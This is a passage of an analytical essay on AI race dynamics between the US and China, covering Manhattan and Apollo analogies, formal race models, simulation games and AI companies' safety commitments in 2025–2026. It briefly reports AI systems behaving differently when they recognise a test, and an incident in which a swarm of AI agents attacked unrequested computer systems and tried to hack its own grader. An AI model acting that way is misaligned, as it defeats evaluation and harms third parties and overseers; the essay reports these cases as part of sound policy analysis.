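| A finished device | Two working designs by August 1945 | Models that developers keep improving | Poorly |

*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) mainly objects that an AGI project would lack a defined goal. Matt Chessen worked on AI policy as an American diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They point out that the Manhattan Project was designed for a single use. They expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology that will most benefit whichever country applies it best, and they call the idea of AGI as a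 "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided.

Aschenbrenner could reply that a programme needs to aim at only one capability, automated AI research, and that the rest would follow. That goal is fairly definite, but there would be no equivalent of the Trinity test, where the physicists knew from the flash that they had succeeded. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that the most capable AI systems can often recognize a test and sometimes behave differently during one. An AGI programme could therefore reach its goal without anyone knowing whether the system was safe.

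The historian Adam Tooze focuses more on who funds the work. Companies such as DuPont built and ran plants for the bomb project, but the government planned, scheduled and coordinated the work, as the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out. Tooze writes in a Financial Times column that AI grew out of search engines and advertising, and that Wall Street now finances much of its expansion. The leading figures are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest, so when they warn about existential risk, people immediately suspect them of wanting rules that protect their market position.

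Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market, whereas stopping the AI boom might. The Army took over a field with no customers or shareholders to object, so a state takeover of AI would be a much bigger step than the analogy suggests. The same is true of a pause, so Tooze's point also complicates the case made by critics of racing.

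Tooze also thinks the analogy misrepresents the danger. The first atomic bombs could destroy cities, but not civilization. The risk to humanity came with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, by which time private contractors were working hard to keep the government alarmed and spending. If AI needs a nuclear comparison, the 1950s seem a better match than 1942. He suspects that people prefer the wartime story because they know it ended in victory.

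The law professors Arbel and Tokson argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that knowledge about AI spreads so quickly that a leader who speeds up often helps its rivals catch up. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. The bombing of Hiroshima similarly showed other governments that an atomic bomb would work, which none of them could be sure of before.

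A commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* defends the analogy by arguing that electricity and the internet had no single hard part that a government could guard, whereas AGI has the weights of the finished model and the algorithms that make training cheaper. If those become vital national secrets, the commenter argues, the researchers who know them will probably end up inside something like the Manhattan Project. This explains well why a government might want secrecy, but it doesn't show that secrecy would work. Arbel and Tokson think that models in companies' networked data centres are easier targets than nuclear secrets in classified facilities.

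Of the Manhattan Project's features, physical scarcity applies best to AI. By August 1945 the project had produced enough material for only about three bombs, and developers of frontier AI similarly need chips and power that few can obtain. Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads last for decades, such as the lead in the lithography machines that make the most advanced chips. But a trained model, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and scarcity limits copying much less than training.

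Arbel and Tokson's most basic objection is that the AI race has no finish line. They argue that the only lasting way to win would be to conquer China, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and that politicians who want this should say so. The obvious counterargument is that an intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because technologies usually show diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity would still be bottlenecks. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, and think the use of AI coding agents to build new AI systems may already be an early stage of such an explosion. If it continues, the race does have something like a finish line, but the AI might win instead of any country.

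### The Apollo alternative

Chessen and Martell still want America to lead the world in AGI and to run a national mega-project, but they would model it on the Apollo programme. Unlike the Manhattan Project, Apollo was civilian and public. It cost about the same share of GDP, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today.

They fear that a secret, military and centralized programme would make Americans distrust AI, much as nuclear power suffered from its association with nuclear weapons. Like Aschenbrenner, they think China could outbuild America in data centres and power plants, so America might lose a contest of that kind. An Apollo-style programme would fund:

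- education and local advisers to help small businesses adopt AI
- civilian uses, such as health care and personalized teaching
- technical approaches that companies neglect
- research on safety and security
- national datasets and a large expansion of energy production.

It would also include diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China. Chessen and Martell argue that China would find a peaceful scientific project less threatening than a military one.

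AI safety researchers would see this as an improvement, since outsiders could see what the programme was doing. But the proposal treats safety mainly as a way to earn trust and speed up adoption. Chessen and Martell say little about what the programme should do if its researchers concluded that the next system was too dangerous to build. The sum is also less impressive than it looks, because American companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A public programme of that size would not determine how fast AI develops, but it could add research that the market neglects.

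Apollo is also an odd choice because its goal was as narrow as the Manhattan Project's and it was openly a race against the Soviet Union. Arbel and Tokson use the flag on the Moon as their example of a real finish line. However, President Kennedy proposed a joint American-Soviet mission to the Moon in 1963, two years after he started the race. The proposal failed, but a similar one would have been very hard to make about a secret weapon.

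### What the bomb project's history supports

Critics of racing often say that the United States built the atomic bomb to beat a nonexistent rival. A Common Dreams article opposing a second Manhattan Project makes a similar claim, that the German threat had largely subsided by the time the first one began.

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl write in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) that Hitler decided against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb in June 1942. Albert Speer, his armaments minister, and the German physicists had estimated that a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. The essay *Are you really in a race?* adds that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere. Speer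 told a version of that story in his memoirs decades later, so it deserves some caution.

But the Americans knew none of this in 1942. Firm evidence came only in November 1944, when an intelligence team in Strasbourg found papers showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. Belfield and Ruhl accept that the scientists were "surely right" to push for the project, given what they knew. But they argue that better intelligence could have saved vast resources and delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons.

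More worryingly, the project continued for another nine months after November 1944, through Germany's surrender in May 1945, and the United States used the bombs against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that Germany was not building a bomb, but almost nobody followed him. America was still at war, and people who had spent years working on the bomb wanted to see whether it worked. A government that started an AGI programme because of China might also find new reasons to continue if the Chinese threat turned out to be imaginary.

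The critics are also right about spies. Klaus Fuchs, another Los Alamos physicist, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 was a close copy. Belfield and Ruhl rightly conclude that the American sprint sped up the Soviet one, but the effect may have been small. David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, thinks that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, which affected the pace more than anything else did. A thief who stole an AI model's weights could run the model on any suitable chips he already had, so espionage would probably matter more in a race for AGI than it did for the bomb.

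The claim that dissenting scientists had little influence needs more qualification. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under James Franck urged the government to demonstrate the bomb on an uninhabited area before using it on Japan. Four senior colleagues, including Oppenheimer, advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Szilard's petition spent weeks in Army channels, and Truman probably never saw it.

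As Szilard's career suggests, scientists had far more influence at the beginning than they did later. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) argues that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and therefore a heavy responsibility, which is nearly the opposite of the usual lesson. America would probably not have built a bomb so soon without them. AI researchers today can resign and tell millions of people why, as Coxon did. They would lose much of that freedom inside a classified programme, so the history works better as an argument against joining one than as a description of AI companies now.

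The history of the Manhattan Project is also fairly discouraging. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb for the reasons physicists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. He found their reasons "eerily similar" to those of AI developers and concluded that, if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will very probably build it. He also acknowledges that the bomb may have helped prevent another world war, a benefit the critics tend to leave out.

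### How a race can make itself true

A race is self-fulfilling when each side starts racing only because it believes the other is racing. Both beliefs then become true, and each government can cite the other's programme as proof that it was right all along.

Whether this can happen depends on what each side stands to gain. Suppose a government values the four possible outcomes as follows, where higher is better:

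| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 4 | 1 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that the rival is racing, holding back is worth 4 − 3*p* on average and racing is worth 3 − *p*. Racing is better for the government only if *p* is above 50%. An alarming essay or a bad intelligence report that moved its estimate from 40% to 60% would be enough to start a race, even if nothing had changed in the rival's country. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma because each side would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

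If racing against a rival who holds back is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice for every value of *p*, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Correcting a false belief about the rival would then no longer help. This is, in simplified form, the disagreement between Clare and Futerman. People who worry about self-fulfilling races assume that a unilateral win is worth less than mutual restraint, perhaps because the winner might lose control of what it had built. Grace (2026) makes that assumption explicit in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She accepts that the companies are going fast and say they are racing, but denies that going fast is clearly good for them, even from a selfish standpoint.

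Concern about the word "race" is older than the current rivalry over AGI. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, separated the risks of the race narrative from the risks of an actual race. The narrative can discourage cooperation and careful debate even if nobody is racing. An actual race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. They didn't claim that the narrative was entirely invented. Companies were already competing for scarce researchers in 2018, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

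Arbel and Tokson call the race a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. They explain it with the security dilemma from international relations, in which one state builds up its strength to be safe, another sees this as a threat and responds, and both end up less safe. There is still little evidence that this has happened in AI, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives one suggestive example from a 2025 conference in Shanghai. The White House had just published an action plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

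The standard historical example is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, joined the effort to catch up. Belfield and Ruhl quote his later account of a 1961 intelligence estimate, which put the Soviet force at four such missiles, when the United States had about forty.

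The Army and the Navy had doubted the missile gap, but their superiors sidelined them. Belfield and Ruhl argue that no Soviet first strike was coming, so the American sprint did not deter one, and that it hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. They think AI may be even easier to misjudge, because software is harder to verify than missiles, and they cite the engineer Missy Cummings's argument that a country could easily fake an advance in AI. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did something similar with missiles when he boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages.

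The missile gap doesn't show that governments always exaggerate their rivals' strength. President Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* credits him and his defence secretaries with a more sophisticated view than the critics who raised the alarm. Using 51 predictions that defence secretaries had given to Congress, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974) showed that after the gap vanished, American officials underestimated future Soviet missile deployments for much longer than they had overestimated them. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

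Supporters of racing can read that reversal as a sign that the alarmists were early rather than wrong. Critics can say that the American build-up helped provoke the Soviet one, as it would in a self-fulfilling race. The Soviet leaders' humiliating retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also gave them a strong reason to build more missiles, whatever the Americans had believed in 1958. The case shows that a great power can badly misjudge a race, but it is much weaker evidence that the misjudgement created one.

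### Is China racing to AGI?

American politicians mostly treat the race as a fact. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote the 2018 paper with Cave, argues that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he writes, and he finds the strong version of the story almost exclusively in the West. He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but mainly between American companies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes *The Most Dangerous Fiction* at length.

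He also notes that many of the people who promote the story profit from it. In one example from Transformer's history, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A sales pitch can still be true, so the evidence about China has to be judged separately.

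China's public policy supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. Its 2017 plan set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which started much of the American alarm. But the AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. The usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds much less threatening.

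In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke add that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was close. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of major investment in a Manhattan-style project. Transformer reported in May 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a serious state programme would need.

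Funding figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu, one of the leading Chinese developers, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so they have tended to compete on efficiency and adoption.

Chinese labs' statements about AGI are more mixed. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build it. Some prominent Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think true AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world. A lab that believes this has less reason to put all its resources into ever-larger language models. But a private company could reach AGI first without a national plan, since American companies came close to the frontier without one.

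Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote both pieces on China, and Transformer based much of its article on a paper he co-authored. Rendall and colleagues, who also cite his work, reach a similar but more cautious conclusion, that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". There is also evidence on the other side. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a Bank of China announcement of a one-trillion-yuan AI investment and a Reuters report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. A government might take both steps for a strategically important industry without aiming at AGI, but they show that Beijing doesn't regard AI as an ordinary industry.

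Public documents are also a poor guide to secret programmes. A foreigner who read American newspapers and budgets in 1943 would not have found the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing about fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably building a bomb. Equivalent signs of a secret Chinese programme would be leading researchers who stopped publishing, or large amounts of computing power that disappeared from the market. For now, though, Chinese labs are releasing their best-known models for anyone to download.

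*The Great AI Game* describes a consistent pattern of open models catching up with the frontier within months, and the House Homeland Security Committee's November 2026 finding about Chinese models fits this pattern. In late 2026 the best Chinese models seem to be some months behind the best American models on the market. The real gap may be larger, since nobody outside the American companies can compare their unreleased models.

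Supporters of racing can accept all of this and still worry that China's leaders could change their minds quickly, as other countries' leaders have. The American government spent two years after Einstein's letter on small studies of uranium, then went from a full commitment in 1942 to a working bomb in three years. Stalin ordered his crash programme within weeks of Hiroshima. If China's leaders changed their minds about AGI as suddenly while only a few months behind, the United States would have hardly any time to react. A Lowy Institute article argues that the fear is already mutual. It describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

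That is a good reason for the United States to watch China closely and guard its models, but a weaker reason to announce a race. Stalin changed his priorities after he saw what the Americans had built, and a public American rush to superintelligence is perhaps the most likely thing to change Beijing's. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to improve AI safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race that China has not clearly joined.

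The small gap is harder to interpret. If American companies stopped while Chinese labs continued at full speed, they would lose their lead within months. But Chinese labs have kept up partly by learning from American models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. To the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, an American slowdown would slow China too, and an American sprint would mostly bring both countries to superintelligence sooner. Nobody has a good estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on copying, and such an estimate would be more useful to policymakers than another comparison of test scores.

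## Safety margins under competition

Critics of a race to superintelligence fear that competition shrinks the safety margin, meaning the time, effort and freedom to delay that a developer can use to make a system safe without losing its position. Supporters of racing reply that a large enough lead restores this margin. Researchers have studied both claims with formal models and simulation games, and since 2025 there has also been evidence about how AI companies behave under pressure.

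### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
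- A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

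Suppose team A has a capability of 1.3 and team B has 1.0, and both know these figures. If enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success, so it will drop all its precautions if that gives it any chance of winning. That would give B a score of 1.0. To stay ahead, A must keep its own score at 1.0 or more, which limits its safety level to at most 0.3. At that level, A wins the race with a 70% chance of disaster.

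If enmity is instead 0.5 and A chooses a safety level of 0.6, A's score is 0.7 and its victory is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to B on average. B could match that score only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, and winning would then be worth 0.3 as well. Since B gains nothing by doing this, A can keep its safety level at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

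Armstrong and his colleagues also worked out the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and each of *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety *s* by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*µ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the cut also adds *x*/*n* to the team's risk of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

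The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to give the chance of disaster when *µ* is 2. At that value, teams' capabilities can differ by up to twice the most a team can gain by dropping its precautions.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
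| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

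Surprisingly, teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Knowing every team's capability is usually the most dangerous case, though when enmity and *µ* are both low, it can be safer than each team knowing only its own.

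These percentages are only illustrations, since nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for AI. The model also builds in part of its conclusion by assuming that precautions slow teams down and that teams cannot stop. Its most useful feature for this debate is the enmity parameter, *e*. Race framing pushes *e* towards 1 by encouraging each government to see the other's success as a catastrophe. Aschenbrenner might say that high enmity towards a dictatorship is justified, but enmity makes the race equally dangerous whether or not it is justified.

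### When rivals can respond to each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes one assumption in *Racing to the Precipice* and gets a different result about information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the best score always wins. The 2023 paper lets luck play a part and calls the importance of a lead "decisiveness". With a lead of 0.3, the leader wins about 57% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and about 95% of the time if it is 10.

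Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that public knowledge of capabilities is the most dangerous case when decisiveness is high. But in their main example, public knowledge becomes safer than private knowledge once decisiveness falls below 6. Cutting corners then improves the chance of winning only slightly, so even closely matched rivals keep most of their precautions. They expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an improved version of an existing one. Frontier AI may fit that description fairly well, which is a reason to be cautious about publishing exactly how far each developer has got.

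The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Each team in the Oxford model chooses its safety level once, whereas the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can change speed at any time and observe each other's actions. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits.

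Suppose that the profits of two evenly matched firms would grow by 10% a year if both raced, and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. Pacing gives up five percentage points of growth, so both firms are better off pacing if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5% a year. Whether they actually do so depends on the level of risk:

- At low risk, they race.
- At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
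- At high risk, only pacing is stable.

Greater danger can therefore produce more restraint, because each firm knows that its rival also wants to survive and will respond to any speed-up. But the firms in the example count only their own lost profits, so they could still knowingly accept a 4% chance of catastrophe every year. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the harm to everyone else would find pacing easier.

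Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain in their model. If a firm can hide new capabilities until release, it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more attractive. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also models two firms. In that model, competition pushes the technology up to a definite level of danger even when each firm can observe the other perfectly, and the danger rises further when information arrives more slowly. Openness helps in these models because a firm that sees a rival speeding up can still respond.

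A laboratory that warns about a dangerous capability can also reveal to rivals that it is making progress. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, studied a laboratory deciding whether to issue such a warning. If the laboratory warns only to reduce a shared danger, its warnings lower the overall risk of an accident, even though some make the rival speed up. If outsiders reward laboratories for warnings, the warnings might not lower that risk.

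### Forty-three simulated races

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about an AI race. Three facilitators ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which stood for about two years, a team chose two policy actions and decided how to divide its AI research between capabilities and safety. Teams could keep some choices secret. The facilitator then decided the outcome, often with dice.

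Companies in the game often told governments how important safety was while neglecting it in their own research. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay, but no team delayed because of imminent safety concerns. In a few games, players agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but at least one party usually cheated. Players sometimes paused before anyone had reached AGI, and those games often went better.

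In the games, nationalization solved the coordination problem most effectively and gave players their best chance of winning, especially alongside international agreements. This finding is awkward for critics of a state programme. Players found nationalization much easier in China than in America, where companies in public-private partnerships often kept the final say over deployment.

A game like this is weak evidence about what states would do. The players risked nothing, and a team that waited on the final turn had no later turn in which to benefit. The designers made the game a race with formal victory conditions and deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected in reality. Most players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so we can learn little about Beijing from how they portrayed Chinese leaders. The facilitators also designed the game and helped write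 the paper, and they completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. The refusals to delay are still worth taking seriously, because at least 39 games included people who worked in AI or AI governance or were training to, and many of them already knew the arguments for caution. The game can't show that a president would refuse to delay, but it suggests that understanding the danger isn't enough to make people stop at the last moment.

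### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Some of the clearest evidence comes from companies' changes to their own safety rules. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

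That same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could relax some requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to make it only if overall risk would not rise meaningfully. The revision closely resembles the formal model, in which a team's safety level depends on its rival's.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while its competitors pushed ahead. Statements like Kaplan's show that two leading companies considered competition a respectable reason for promising less. They can't prove that competition was the cause, because a company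 that wanted looser rules for other reasons might well give the same explanation.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

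They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he wanted laboratories to start designing these tools before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". More than 1,300 people had signed by late September.

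The statement is good evidence that many insiders feel trapped. But they chose to sign it, and their employers might profit from some possible remedies. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies.

In September, Amodei went further and called for companies to improve AI more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been speeding up its own development across the industry since roughly that summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading their performance. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar motives might be able to take over the entire internet.

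Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which is also the one that disadvantages it least in a race. Amodei stressed that "pacing does not mean halting" training or technical progress.

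In November he set out principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also rejects a stop. He considers it infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

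Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks companies can counteract it with a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract talent and customers and push competitors to adopt the same practices. He acknowledges that a company sets a more powerful example when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If Anthropic's competitors have sped up similarly, a company that paused for six months to do safety work would now fall behind by about as much progress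 as it would previously have lost in a year.

Outsiders can check only part of this. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small and imprecise survey of how people used the model. In November METR had access to internal data, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The same conflict between warning people and helping rivals appears in Ding's model. Anthropic may have been right to worry, but the removal meant the public had to take more of the estimate on trust.

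### Does a lead buy time?

The best reply from people who favor racing accepts nearly all of this. Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind. His figures are a two-year lead and six months of safety work, and Amodei used the same ones in his ChinaTalk interview in February 2025. Amodei added that if America and China were level, America would have to worry both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would dominate it.

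Amodei also noted that a country can get ahead by speeding up, which leaves it less time to be careful, or by holding its rival back. He favoured restricting chip exports because it widens the gap without requiring America to go faster. This is a better version of the argument than a call to speed up, and someone who opposes an AGI Manhattan Project could accept it.

The Oxford model supports the basic idea, since the leader's safety level rises with its lead. When enmity is 1 in the model, the leader can take every precaution only if its lead is at least as long as the delay those precautions cause, so six months of safety work requires a six-month lead. In September 2026, Amodei hoped that slowing down would give developers "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. The best Chinese models were only some months behind, so the American lead would cover only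 part of that time.

That comparison may be too pessimistic, even leaving aside any extra lead in unreleased models, because AI systems that speed up capability research may speed up safety research too. Aschenbrenner relies heavily on this possibility. Faster safety research would help only if people could trust the work of the systems they were trying to make safe.

A large lead can also make the other side more reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models this effect. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, the state that is behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a bigger gap raises the risk, according to a summary of the results by Emery-Xu and his co-authors. The state that is behind may gamble because it has so little to lose. If race framing increases enmity, it therefore makes a large lead less safe while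 encouraging a country to seek one.

The leader would also need to know how far ahead it was. Anthropic's essay on 2028 described the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial, but such a lead doesn't translate directly into months, and a rival that steals a finished model can skip much of the work. Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising, and it often surprised teams late in the game. A government that believed it was two years ahead might spend six months on safety and then learn that its rival had held a copy of its model all along. A cautious government would therefore assume that its lead was smaller than it looked and spend less of it on safety.

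The hardest question is whether the leader would pause development. American companies have led the field for years, and none has used that lead for a long pause. Aschenbrenner, however, thinks the time for a pause will come during the intelligence explosion, and until recently safety researchers had less to learn from one. Amodei similarly thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

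Rival companies would also have to coordinate before any of them could use the national lead for safety work, which Aschenbrenner gives as a reason for a state programme. But Amodei pointed out in the ChinaTalk interview that Western companies can all come under the same law, which would let them slow down together while remaining private. The argument that a lead gives time for safety work therefore supports regulation at least as much as it supports a state programme. Either way, the government would have to want to use the lead for safety.

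### Companies and states

Nearly all the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns companies competing for customers, investors and staff. OpenAI's change to its framework applied to any other frontier developer, and the most obvious ones are American. These episodes are therefore not direct evidence of how the American and Chinese governments would behave.

Competition between states is less worrying than competition between companies in some ways, since a government has no shareholders to satisfy and can afford to wait for revenue, and there would be only two main contestants. It is more worrying in others, because no court can enforce a common rule on both countries, they can keep more secrets, and each may regard the other's victory as a threat to its survival. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a historical example of the danger, the anthrax leak from a Soviet weapons laboratory in Sverdlovsk,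 which killed dozens of people. The United States had already given up its biological weapons by then, so a state can take terrible risks in secret even when its supposed competitor has stopped competing.

Rivalry with China also gives companies a reason not to halt development. One of Amodei's three arguments against a halt is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that international competition would make margins for error "increasingly small". These are insiders' judgements about a pressure that is hard to observe, and the China argument would be convenient for a company with commercial reasons to continue.

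The Oxford model gives a rough idea of what might happen if an AGI Manhattan Project replaced commercial competition with competition between states. Suppose five companies are racing with an enmity of 0.5, *µ* is 2, and everyone knows everyone's capability. The chance of disaster is 45%. If governments merged the companies into two national teams and nothing else changed, the risk would fall to 23%, which is why Armstrong and his colleagues recommended encouraging teams to merge. But if the governments justified the merger by describing the race as a fight for national survival, and enmity rose to 1, the risk would be 42%, and nearly all the benefit of having fewer competitors would disappear.

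## Decisive military advantage and the risk of war

In the Oxford model, a team that falls behind can only cut its precautions, but a state that fell behind in a race to superintelligence could also attack the leader. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the reason for racing, that superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, would also give the state that was behind good reason to attack.

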